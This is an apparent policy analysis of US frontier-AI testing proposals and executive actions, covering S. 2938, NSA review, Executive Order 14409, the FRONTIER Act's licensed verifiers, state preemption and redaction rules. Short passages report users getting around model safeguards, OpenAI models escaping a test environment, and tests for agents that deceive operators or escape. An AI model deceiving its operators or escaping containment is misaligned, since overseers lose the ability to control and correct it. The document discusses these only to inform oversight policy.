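S. 2938 allows a developer to release its model if it participates in the programme and supplies what the Secretary of Energy requests, whatever the tests find. Even if testers found that the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the developer could apparently release it without violating the bill, although doing so might violate other laws.

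The lack of a standard could also hurt developers. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define participation. An energy secretary could keep asking for material, or insist that a developer is not participating until the tests are complete. A developer that released the model anyway would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The department might therefore be able to delay a model indefinitely without having to find that it was dangerous.

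This vagueness makes more sense given that the bill is meant to collect evidence for Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal in effect postponed deciding what a model must do to pass until the government had tested some. The department would have to update its recommendation on permanent oversight at least once a year. The programme would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if such a system seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

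The programme reappeared in March 2026 in Sen. Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a Republican discussion draft. The contents list posted by her office includes a title with the same headings as the operative parts of S. 2938: definitions, an obligation to participate (with penalties), and the evaluation programme. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* also describes an Energy Department programme to study loss of control and adversaries' possible use of AI as a weapon.

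Blackburn's draft package would combine that programme with provisions that override some state AI laws, phase out the main liability shield for online platforms and declare that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use. A senator who likes the testing programme might well oppose the package because of any one of these provisions. On the day Blackburn released the draft, the White House recommended that Congress not create a new AI rulemaking body and instead rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards.

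### Review by the NSA and continuous testing

Newer proposals would have the National Security Agency (NSA) do the testing. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence from communications and helps protect sensitive government networks. Sen. Mark Warner's July bill would give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. On September 18, Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House.

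*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a federal bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release. The agency would evaluate whether people could use a model for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills describes the review as mandatory but reports no pass mark, deadline or power to refuse a release. Without these details, it is unclear whether the NSA would approve releases or only advise on them.

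Gottheimer had explained his reasoning in June, when the president chose a voluntary system instead. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". He wanted developers to share dangerous models with both the government and the operators of relevant critical infrastructure, so that a power company, for example, could prepare for new kinds of attack. On that view, the review is useful even if officials never block anything, because it gives defenders a head start.

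Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point AI safety framework on October 7. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would set safety standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would then examine the models continuously, rather than only once before release, and independent auditors would check that developers were meeting the standards. Systems with dangerous capabilities, or able to improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get closer review.

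Continuous testing suits a product that changes after release. A developer may fine-tune a model, give it new tools or discover that users have found a way around its safeguards, and a certificate issued months earlier would not account for any of this. But Cantwell's framework has no legislative text and does not specify when a failed test would keep a model off the market. A committee aide told Roll Call that negotiations would determine the means of enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell was not part of the Senate talks led by Majority Leader John Thune, so her framework was a separate starting point.

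### What the executive branch does without a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order instructed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also gave the three agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release models.

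Under the order, officials can get a covered model up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

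The table compares the order with the two bills whose procedures are clearest.

| | Romney bill (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | Results of its own evaluation; more material on request | Code, weights, training data and other material on request | Early access to the model |
| Who runs the process | Commerce | Energy | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency design it |
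| What officials assess | Whether the developer has sufficiently reduced weapons and cyber risks | Likelihood of a wide range of incidents; no pass mark | Cyber capabilities, against a classified benchmark |
| Time allowed | 90 days after accepting the developer's notice | No limit | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |
| Consequence of releasing anyway | Fines for skipping the process; prison for defying a prohibition | Fine of at least $1 million a day for not taking part | None in the order, because taking part is voluntary |

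On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter lets the department require one company to get a licence to export a particular item, without writing a general rule. Mills reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and was the first use of export controls directly on model weights. The letter followed a report that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

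The letter also restricted access by foreign nationals working for Anthropic inside the United States, because US export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. On June 26 the department allowed about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

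On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI called this the best way to work towards wider access but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

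### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics argue that developers now need the government's permission in practice, whatever the order calls the process. A company deciding whether to refuse early access knows that Commerce has already used a letter to take a competitor's models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of advance approval, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's case, which he took as a sign that the administration was not singling out Anthropic.

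Some of these critics do not object to the government blocking a dangerous model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments. Transformer objects that officials acted arbitrarily and after the fact, and suspects that the administration's long feud with Anthropic mattered more than the model did. The restrictions on OpenAI are some evidence against that suspicion, but without a published standard, people outside the government cannot easily rule it out. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a wider pattern of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

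The government maintains that it has created no licensing system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) expressly disclaims mandatory licensing and preclearance, as Pillsbury notes. The order's opening section credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with overly burdensome regulation. The Commerce letter also formally restricted exports and access by foreigners. It did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, and a company able to check its users' nationality might have kept serving them.

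Just Security offers some legal support for taking the disclaimer seriously. It argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a mandatory permit system through the order, which invokes no statute authorising one, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But Commerce did not need the order to restrict Anthropic's models, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already authorised export controls. The Act also exempts most decisions under it from the APA's procedures, so the department could impose a licence requirement on one company without proposing a rule or publishing a standard.

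From June 12 to June 30, "licensing" accurately described Anthropic's situation. The word fits OpenAI less clearly, since it appears to have agreed to an informal request, and two cases in one month do not prove that every frontier developer now needs permission. The August framework would help settle the question, since it presumably sets out what happens when a developer declines to take part or officials dislike what they find. The government has good reason to keep test questions and attack methods secret, but much less reason to hide who makes the decision, how long they have and what a developer can do to satisfy them. As long as it hides those rules, its claim that the system is voluntary is hard to check.

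### Choosing an agency

Commerce already has the main civilian office for testing frontier models, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the office would need.

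Romney's bill was meant to make up for Commerce's limited expertise by bringing in outside experts. The U.S. Senate text authorised $50 million and let the review office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the NSA, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office would also have needed specialists in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. This is a sensible way to find experts, but the Under Secretary would still have answered to a Secretary of Commerce whose department exists largely to promote American business.

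The Energy Department has much more relevant expertise. Its national laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, employ scientists with security clearances and run some of the world's fastest computers. At a hearing on AI and telecommunications, Cantwell said that the laboratories and experts in biodefence, cybersecurity and nuclear security must lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. S. 2938 would use this expertise but authorises no new money for the work. It would also classify the testing, so outside scientists would have little chance to find mistakes in it.

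The NSA would be a strong choice to assess cyberattack risks but a weaker one for biological risks. It is also the most secretive candidate and has its own conflict of interest. The agency gathers intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, and these bills would give it early access to models that are unusually good at finding them. It might want to keep a flaw secret when the public would be safer if the software's maker fixed it.

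An independent body like the one in the 2023 framework would, on paper, be best protected from both commercial and presidential pressure. That protection would be valuable if the administration's treatment of Anthropic reflected a political feud, but it has become harder to provide. The Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that Congress may not shield the single director of an agency from dismissal by the president, and in 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two multi-member boards while they challenged their dismissals. A new body would also have to recruit all its experts in competition with the companies it regulated.

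Cantwell's aide suggested to Roll Call that people with national security expertise should test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. That division seems right to me in principle, because researchers can usually publish a deception test without helping anyone build a weapon, and others can then try to repeat it. Someone would still have to combine the results into one decision about the model.

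The Senate negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests when Stan described their talks in September. Sen. Amy Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Sen. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" but did not say whether they should be officials or private firms. The FRONTIER Act would use private firms.

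## Licensing the auditor: the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no official would approve models before release. Only very large developers, the bill's top tier, would have to hire an IVO.

An IVO would apply a cost-benefit test. Under the July 2026 text posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If an assessor expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits over a year and puts the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 2 percent, the expected loss is $2 billion and the model passes easily.

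The FRONTIER Act defines its standard by comparing a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a model could apparently pass even if its developer had refused to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. Under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, a court could have considered that refusal. The FRONTIER Act also leaves open whose benefits count and over how many years, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Under Secretary could reduce such differences through the rules the bill calls for, which would set minimum requirements for assessments.

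### Getting and losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would prescribe corrections and check that a developer had made them, and how it would keep its methods current. The plan would also cover the qualifications of the applicant's staff and any subcontractors.

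Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach the acceptable level. No plan could meet that condition if it is read literally, because an IVO can only recommend changes and a developer may ignore them.

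The bill doesn't define independence. The licensing rules would require IVOs to disclose their funding and revenue sources, and to check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. A strict rule on industry ties could exclude many of the people best able to test a frontier model, since a lot of them have worked for a developer. The rules would also provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on issuing and revoking licences. For example, a panel of biologists could assess whether an applicant's tests usefully measure a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

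The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work, if it lost its independence, if its methods were obsolete, or if it breached its statutory duties.

An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer then failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put every weakness it finds in writing. To revoke a licence on this ground, the Under Secretary might have to decide whether a particular model's safeguards were adequate, although the bill provides no similar proceeding against the developer.

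Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, considers revocable licences a major strength of the bill. It argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, whereas a test written into statute would soon be outdated. The government could remove a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". But catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO might work for years without a visible failure. Officials would have to judge it mostly on near misses and repeat assessments.

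### The assessment calendar

A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity for the work, or within 90 days of becoming very large, whichever was later. The IVO could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. The developer could impose security measures to protect its trade secrets, but the IVO's report would have to describe any material limits on the IVO's access. Assessments would cover both released models and those the developer uses only internally.

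The IVO would choose how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would also have to issue a supplemental report if new information, emerging abilities or changes to a model undermined an earlier report. The table gives the deadlines, counted from the day the developer receives the report.

| Step | Regular assessment | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer | Day 0 | Day 0, within 7 days of the IVO's decision that earlier conclusions or statements no longer hold |
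| Developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| IVO gives the developer its opinion of that response | Within 7 days of receiving it | Within 7 days of receiving it |
| Developer reports to the Under Secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |
| Next report | Within six months | Whenever another trigger arises |

The day-0 report would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, identify any deficiencies and recommend corrections. The IVO's lead assessor would have to certify that the report omitted nothing material. The Under Secretary would receive it at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not withhold an unfavorable report.

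The IVO would give its later opinion to the developer, which would include it in its own post-assessment report along with a summary of the IVO's key findings. The developer might be tempted to soften that summary, but officials would already have the original. A material misrepresentation could cost the developer up to $1 million for each day it continued.

An IVO might file a supplemental report if it approved a model's safeguards in January and learned in March that the model was much better at cyberattacks than the tests had shown. It would also have to report if a developer's earlier promise to the Under Secretary turned out to be inaccurate. Each supplemental report would state whether the problem threatened an imminent catastrophe.

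The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, check that a developer had made corrections, or respond to a significant change in risk. The Under Secretary could require a report from "a licensed IVO", which apparently need not be the one the developer hired. Using a different firm would be a useful check on an IVO that had become too friendly with its client.

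None of these deadlines depends on a model's release date. A developer could release several models between two regular reports, and it would not have to wait for an opinion before releasing any of them.

### The compliance audit

Large developers below the very large tier would need only a yearly compliance audit by an outside firm, which would not need a licence. Like the Illinois audit, this one would check whether the developer had followed its own frontier AI framework, not whether the framework was good enough.

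Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test once a year whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. A compliance auditor would check that the developer ran the test. An IVO would also assess whether testing once a year was enough, whether the test was hard enough and whether the developer responded sensibly to the result. Very large developers would need both the audit and the IVO assessment.

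Federal rules could make the compliance audit more demanding than its counterpart in Illinois. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a rule could require every large developer to commit to more frequent tests, and the auditor would then check that the developer met that commitment. But the federal audit would cover only compliance with the framework, while Illinois auditors must also check compliance with the state law's transparency duties.

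Oddly, the FRONTIER Act protects the compliance auditor from financial pressure more firmly than it protects IVOs. Like Illinois, it bans the auditor from having shared financial interests or being paid by result, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules.

### After a finding that safeguards are inadequate

If an IVO reported that a developer's safeguards were inadequate and then rejected the developer's response, the Under Secretary would find out within 30 days of the first report. The Under Secretary could inspect the unredacted evidence, order another assessment or tighten the minimum requirements for every developer's framework. The US Attorney General could sue if the developer had missed a deadline, denied the IVO access, misled officials or broken its own framework. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive federal reports could bring similar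 suits.

The July bill doesn't make inadequate safeguards a violation in themselves. It requires a developer to describe how it will carry out the IVO's recommendations, but no provision clearly requires it to carry them out. The bill does mention "corrective action obligations", and it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. An official might try to use this language to require developers to act, but the instruction to write rules appears in a list about licensing and overseeing IVOs, so a developer could argue that it applies only to IVOs.

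The Under Secretary therefore could not fine a developer, order it to fix its safeguards or delay a release merely because an IVO had found the safeguards inadequate. If a weakness was serious but not yet an emergency, the developer would decide whether to fix it and when to release the model. If an IVO concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could consider an emergency order.

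The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to this gap. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the bill's power to halt deployment but criticised the bill for leaving the first decision to developers. ARI argues that a company with a strong incentive to release a model should not decide whether its benefits justify its risks. An IVO would assess that balance itself, but ARI is right that the company could release the model anyway. Fathom supports the bill but also wants the government to have more ways to make developers close known gaps early.

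An unfavorable assessment would still put some pressure on the developer. The developer would have to publish a redacted version, which customers, investors and insurers could read. If the model later caused harm, victims could use the assessment's warning as evidence that the developer had been negligent. This pressure might make a cautious company fix its safeguards, but it would have much less effect on one that feared falling behind its competitors.

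### Who chooses the verifier, and who can sue it

Under the July text, each very large developer chooses its own IVO. This creates a conflict of interest like the one credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis, when they depended on fees from the companies whose securities they rated and gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed. IVOs would have very few customers, so losing one could ruin a small firm. An IVO with a reputation for strict assessments might struggle to find work even if its licence was secure.

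In *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from Lori Trahan's office, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman defends a competitive market and wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. But competition would reward careful work only if developers or officials could recognise it and wanted to pay for it. Developers might prefer an IVO that was easy to satisfy.

The bill offers some protection against this by having the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the AI industry and can meet demand. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this as a sign that the sponsors have learned from finance. The reports would alert Congress to a problem, but they would come after the assessments, and the office could only recommend changes.

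A 2013 paper by Esther Duflo and colleagues offers evidence that a different system for choosing and paying auditors works better. It describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much random assignment achieved on its own. The results also may not apply to frontier AI audits, since judging a model's risks is much harder than measuring smoke.

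The July bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A person could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost a billion dollars in a cyberattack, for example, could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had deliberately ignored the danger. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. An IVO that followed its statutory duties and the government's rules could not be held liable.

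A reasonable argument for some immunity is that few firms could buy insurance against a billion-dollar disaster, and without protection the only willing verifiers might be reckless or very large. But this is a better argument for capping damages, or for immunity for honest mistakes, than for near-total immunity. Trahan's office did not mention the immunity in its July summary of the bill, so the sponsors' reasons for it are unclear.

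The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but its civil penalties cover only developers. The main threat to a bad IVO would therefore be losing its licence, though general federal laws against lying to the government would still apply.

### Trahan's November revisions

Pressure to change the bill grew after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July. In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models and have a committee amend and vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The July text therefore remains the only one with precise deadlines and duties.

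Trahan's revisions would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed official. In the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. Confirmation would let senators question a nominee in public about how strictly the office would treat developers. The official would still depend on the president, who could normally dismiss them.

The revisions also provide for the assignment of evaluators, so a developer would no longer simply choose its own. This addresses the most obvious weakness in the July design, but evaluators would still face some pressure to please the developer if they relied on it for payment or if it could repeatedly reject assignments. The official making the assignments would also need protection from lobbying.

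Corrective orders would make an even bigger difference because officials could require a developer to fix its safeguards before the danger became an emergency, as Fathom had asked. A corrective order would also be a government decision about one developer, whereas an IVO's recommendation is a private firm's opinion. The bill text will have to specify what evidence officials need, how quickly a developer must comply and whether it can release a model in the meantime.

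### Which state procedures would remain

The November revisions would preserve stronger state laws, a reversal for sponsors who had presented a single national standard as one of the bill's main benefits. In July, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and Trahan said it would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Their argument was strongest for reporting duties, because filing slightly different forms on different deadlines adds work without necessarily making anyone safer.

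Obernolte and Trahan had already narrowed preemption once. The June draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content, according to a document from Trahan's office reported by ArcaMax. The July preemption clause covers catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people who use AI, and protections for children. According to Trahan's office, in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, that change persuaded the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, to back the bill.

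The table compares the likely effects on four state procedures. The last column is tentative because a summary is not enough to determine what counts as a stronger law.

| State procedure | June draft | July bill | November revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day incident reports | Displaced for three years | Displaced with no end date | Probably displaced if the federal deadline stays at 72 hours |
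| New York's power to require further safety reports | Displaced for three years | Displaced with no end date | Could survive where New York asks for more |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Displaced for three years | Displaced with no end date | Could survive, because it also covers transparency duties |
| California's training-data summaries | Displaced for three years | Apparently preserved | Apparently preserved |

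The July bill would replace much of the state law it displaces, in some respects with stricter duties. It treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, which California law does not. Its penalties can accumulate daily. State attorneys general could receive federal reports and enforce the federal duties, but the specialist offices in California and New York would lose most of their role.

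The July clause's section on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size for the model or the developer. A state might therefore be unable to make a smaller company report the theft of its model, even though the federal bill would not require that report. But a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, like the one in SB 1047, does not clearly fall under transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A state could apparently forbid a dangerous release but not require the reports and audits it would need to detect one. Developers would probably still argue in court that such a ban conflicted with the federal system.

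The July preemption clause also has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. IVO assessments could take much longer, because the Under Secretary would first have to write rules and license a firm. If the clause displaced existing state laws immediately, Californians could lose their legal right to see a developer's framework months before the federal right began. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, told Trahan's office that state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

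The clause may not clearly displace existing state laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in its July summary, but a court would start with the statute's text.

ARI's other main complaint is that the July preemption has no expiry date. A state could not respond to a weak Under Secretary by strengthening its own reporting or auditing rules, however long the weakness lasted. If Trahan's revised text does preserve stronger state laws, it would largely remove that objection, but developers would again face different requirements in different states.

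## What is published, what is redacted and who can contest it

Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a developer publishes its own safety documents and initially decides what to redact. The measures differ on whether the developer must explain its redactions, whether any official sees the redacted text, and who can object.

The developer would publish all the documents in the first six rows of the table. Some of the New York and Illinois entries are tentative. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June federal draft closely tracked the publication duties in all three state laws, which suggests that those laws resemble each other. The Forum did not compare their redaction clauses.

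| Measure and documents | Grounds for redaction | Must the developer explain? | Who gets the full text | Who can challenge a redaction | Are public-records requests barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed): safety protocol, audit report | Public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information | No | Attorney General, on request | Attorney General, in court | Yes, for copies given to the Attorney General |
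| SB 53: framework, transparency report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as is safe | No official | Attorney General, in court | Yes, for incident, internal-risk and employee reports |
| RAISE Act: framework, transparency report | Probably as in California | Probably | No official, unless the state office requires it by rule | Attorney General, in court | Probably as in California |
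| Illinois SB 315: the same, plus audit report | Probably as in California | Probably | The auditor | Attorney General, in court | Probably as in California |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 4: framework, transparency report, compliance audit | California's grounds, plus risk-prevention mechanisms | Yes | Under Secretary | US and participating state attorneys general, in court | No special exemption |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 5: IVO's regular report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, privacy | Yes | Under Secretary; US Attorney General on request | Under Secretary, US and participating state attorneys general, by asking for a review | Yes |
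| 2023 licensing framework: public database of model information | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Romney bill (2024) and S. 2938 (2025): test results | No apparent duty to publish | Not applicable | The department running the process | No one | Ordinary exemptions, including for classified material |

The proposals that give the government the most power over a release would make little information public. S. 2938 provides for a formal report on each model's risks, but the government would deliver it to the developer.

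### California leaves the full text with the developer

Under SB 53, a developer may redact material when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. For example, a company that cut a page of biological test questions might write that the page could help someone make a weapon. The developer can leave out any part of the explanation that would itself give away the secret, and it must keep the full text for five years.

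No state office receives the redacted text. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to send the Attorney General a redacted safety protocol and show the office the unredacted version on request. A state lawyer could have compared the two and judged whether each redaction was reasonably necessary. But SB 1047 did not require developers to explain their redactions, so the public would have known less about why text was missing.

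California's Attorney General can still challenge a redaction under SB 53 by suing a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, since unjustified redactions make a document noncompliant. To prove the case, the office would first have to obtain the full text, perhaps with an investigative subpoena like the one it served on OpenAI in September. It would also need some reason to suspect that the developer had redacted too much.

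That suspicion is most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law. These employees may well have read or written the passages that the company redacted.

SB 53's redaction clause applies only to text that a developer has put in a document. The California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, which can appear in a system card, the technical document many companies already release with a new model. The full assessment can stay private. If a company runs a dozen tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks and summarises them in one paragraph, it has no redactions to justify. The ban on materially misleading statements limits how flattering that paragraph can be, but a selective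 summary is hard for outsiders to detect without seeing the tests.

SB 53 also exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot request them from the state. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify new limits on access to government records, and lawmakers wrote that disclosing this information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason for secrecy during an incident, but the exemption has no end date, and the reason is weaker years after the developer has fixed the problem.

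The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share incident and employee reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks of doing so. From 2027, the emergency office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. There are so few frontier developers that the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying any of them.

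### What the FRONTIER Act would publish

The federal bill would give officials much more unredacted material. A developer that redacts any document it publishes under Section 4 must send the Under Secretary a full copy. Section 4 covers frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports and, apparently, compliance audits.

The July text posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office lets developers redact to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a reason SB 53 does not list. A framework largely describes such mechanisms, so a company could publish the headings and remove much of the substance. Section 4 also requires only that a redaction serve one of the listed purposes, whereas SB 53 requires it to be necessary and Section 5 of the federal bill requires it to be reasonably necessary. The Under Secretary could write stricter standards for developers' justifications but would not have to.

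A developer could also delay publishing its transparency report if it released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. It would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of that release, but it would not have to publish the report until it offered the model without those obligations. Dozens of companies could therefore be using a powerful model before the public could read the report on it.

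For the largest developers, the most important document would be the assessment by their independent verification organization (IVO). The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving a regular assessment report. This duty does not appear to cover supplemental reports, which an IVO must file when an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

Suppose an IVO approves a company's safeguards in January, the company publishes the report in February, and the IVO withdraws its conclusion in a supplemental report in March. The Under Secretary learns of the withdrawal at once, but the company can keep showing the favourable January report on its website. The public might see no correction until August, when the company would have to publish a regular report completed in July.

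The July text also does not require developers to publish the IVO's opinion of their response to a regular report. Readers could learn that the IVO had found a serious weakness and recommended a correction, but not whether it thought the company's plan would work. The opinion is due by day 21 at the latest and the public version by day 30, so including the opinion would not delay publication.

There is a reasonable argument for holding back some supplemental reports, because they may describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit before the developer fixes them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. The FRONTIER Act sets no date for publishing the reports it holds back, though it could set a similar fixed period.

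### Who could ask for a review

Section 5 would let three kinds of official challenge a redaction in an IVO's report: the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General, and any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports. An official who considered a redaction overbroad could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction met the bill's standard, and could read the full report in private. (Oddly, this means that the Under Secretary could ask the Under Secretary for a review.)

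The bill does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds that a developer has redacted too much. But it requires developers to publish a properly redacted copy, so a developer that kept the text hidden would be breaking the law. Attorneys general could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary would not have to publish that finding or the reasons for it.

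Members of the public could not request this review. A biologist who suspected that a company had labelled an embarrassing test result a trade secret could write to a state attorney general, but the office might not pursue it. One reason to involve the states is that a federal official might be reluctant to confront a company the president favoured.

The review procedure applies only to the IVO's report. If a developer removed too much from its framework, transparency report or compliance audit, an attorney general would have to sue.

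### Which officials would see the full reports

The July text contradicts itself in places about who gets a full copy. The table gives the most plausible reading.

| Document | Public | Under Secretary | US Attorney General | Participating state attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Redacted | Full | Redacted | Redacted |
| Compliance audit | Redacted | Probably full | Redacted | Redacted |
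| IVO's regular report | Redacted | Full | Full, on request | Unclear |
| IVO's supplemental report | Nothing | Full | Probably full, on request | Unclear |
| IVO's opinion of the developer's response | Nothing | Full | Unclear | Nothing specified |

The disclosure rules for the compliance audit are the hardest to work out. Section 4(c) requires a developer to send a redacted copy to the Under Secretary and the attorneys general. It then gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access on request to the report "redacted consistent with subsection (f)", which they would seem to have already. But subsection (f) requires a developer who redacts any Section 4 publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version.

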